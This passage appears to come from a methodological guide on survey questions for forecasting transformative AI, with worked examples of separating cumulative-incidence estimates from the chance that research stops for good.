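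| In the actual world, where research could be interrupted or stop for good, what is the probability that nobody builds transformative AI within 1,000 years? | Total chance of never |
| In the actual world, what is the probability that it exists by 2040, 2050, 2100 and 2200? | Cumulative incidence |
| Suppose that something permanently stops AI research in 2040, before transformative AI exists. What is the probability that it would otherwise have arrived by 2050? | Link between stops and AI progress |

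The pre-empted share is the total chance that transformative AI is never built minus the impossible share. A respondent with the views in the worked case would answer 10% for the imagined world and 19.6% for the actual one, giving a pre-empted share of 9.6%. The total should be at least as high as the impossible share, so surveyors could ask anyone who gave a lower total to reconsider.

Both questions need the same 1,000-year limit. Otherwise, a technology that took 1,200 years would count as impossible in the imagined world but as an arrival in the actual one. A minor drawback is that a delay that pushed AI past the limit would count as prevention.

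Surveyors should take the difference between each person's two answers before summarizing across people. The average of those differences always equals the difference between the two averages, but this doesn't always hold for medians.

The question about a stop in 2040 gives a rough test of whether stops are independent of AI progress. Suppose a respondent's curve for the imagined world reaches 40% by 2040 and 55% by 2050. Among the 60% of futures in which AI has not arrived by 2040, it arrives within the next ten years in 15 out of 60, or 25%. If stops were independent, the respondent should also answer 25%. An answer of 60% would mean that the respondent expects stops to come mostly when AI is already close, and anyone converting that forecast should apply a higher stop hazard to the early dates.
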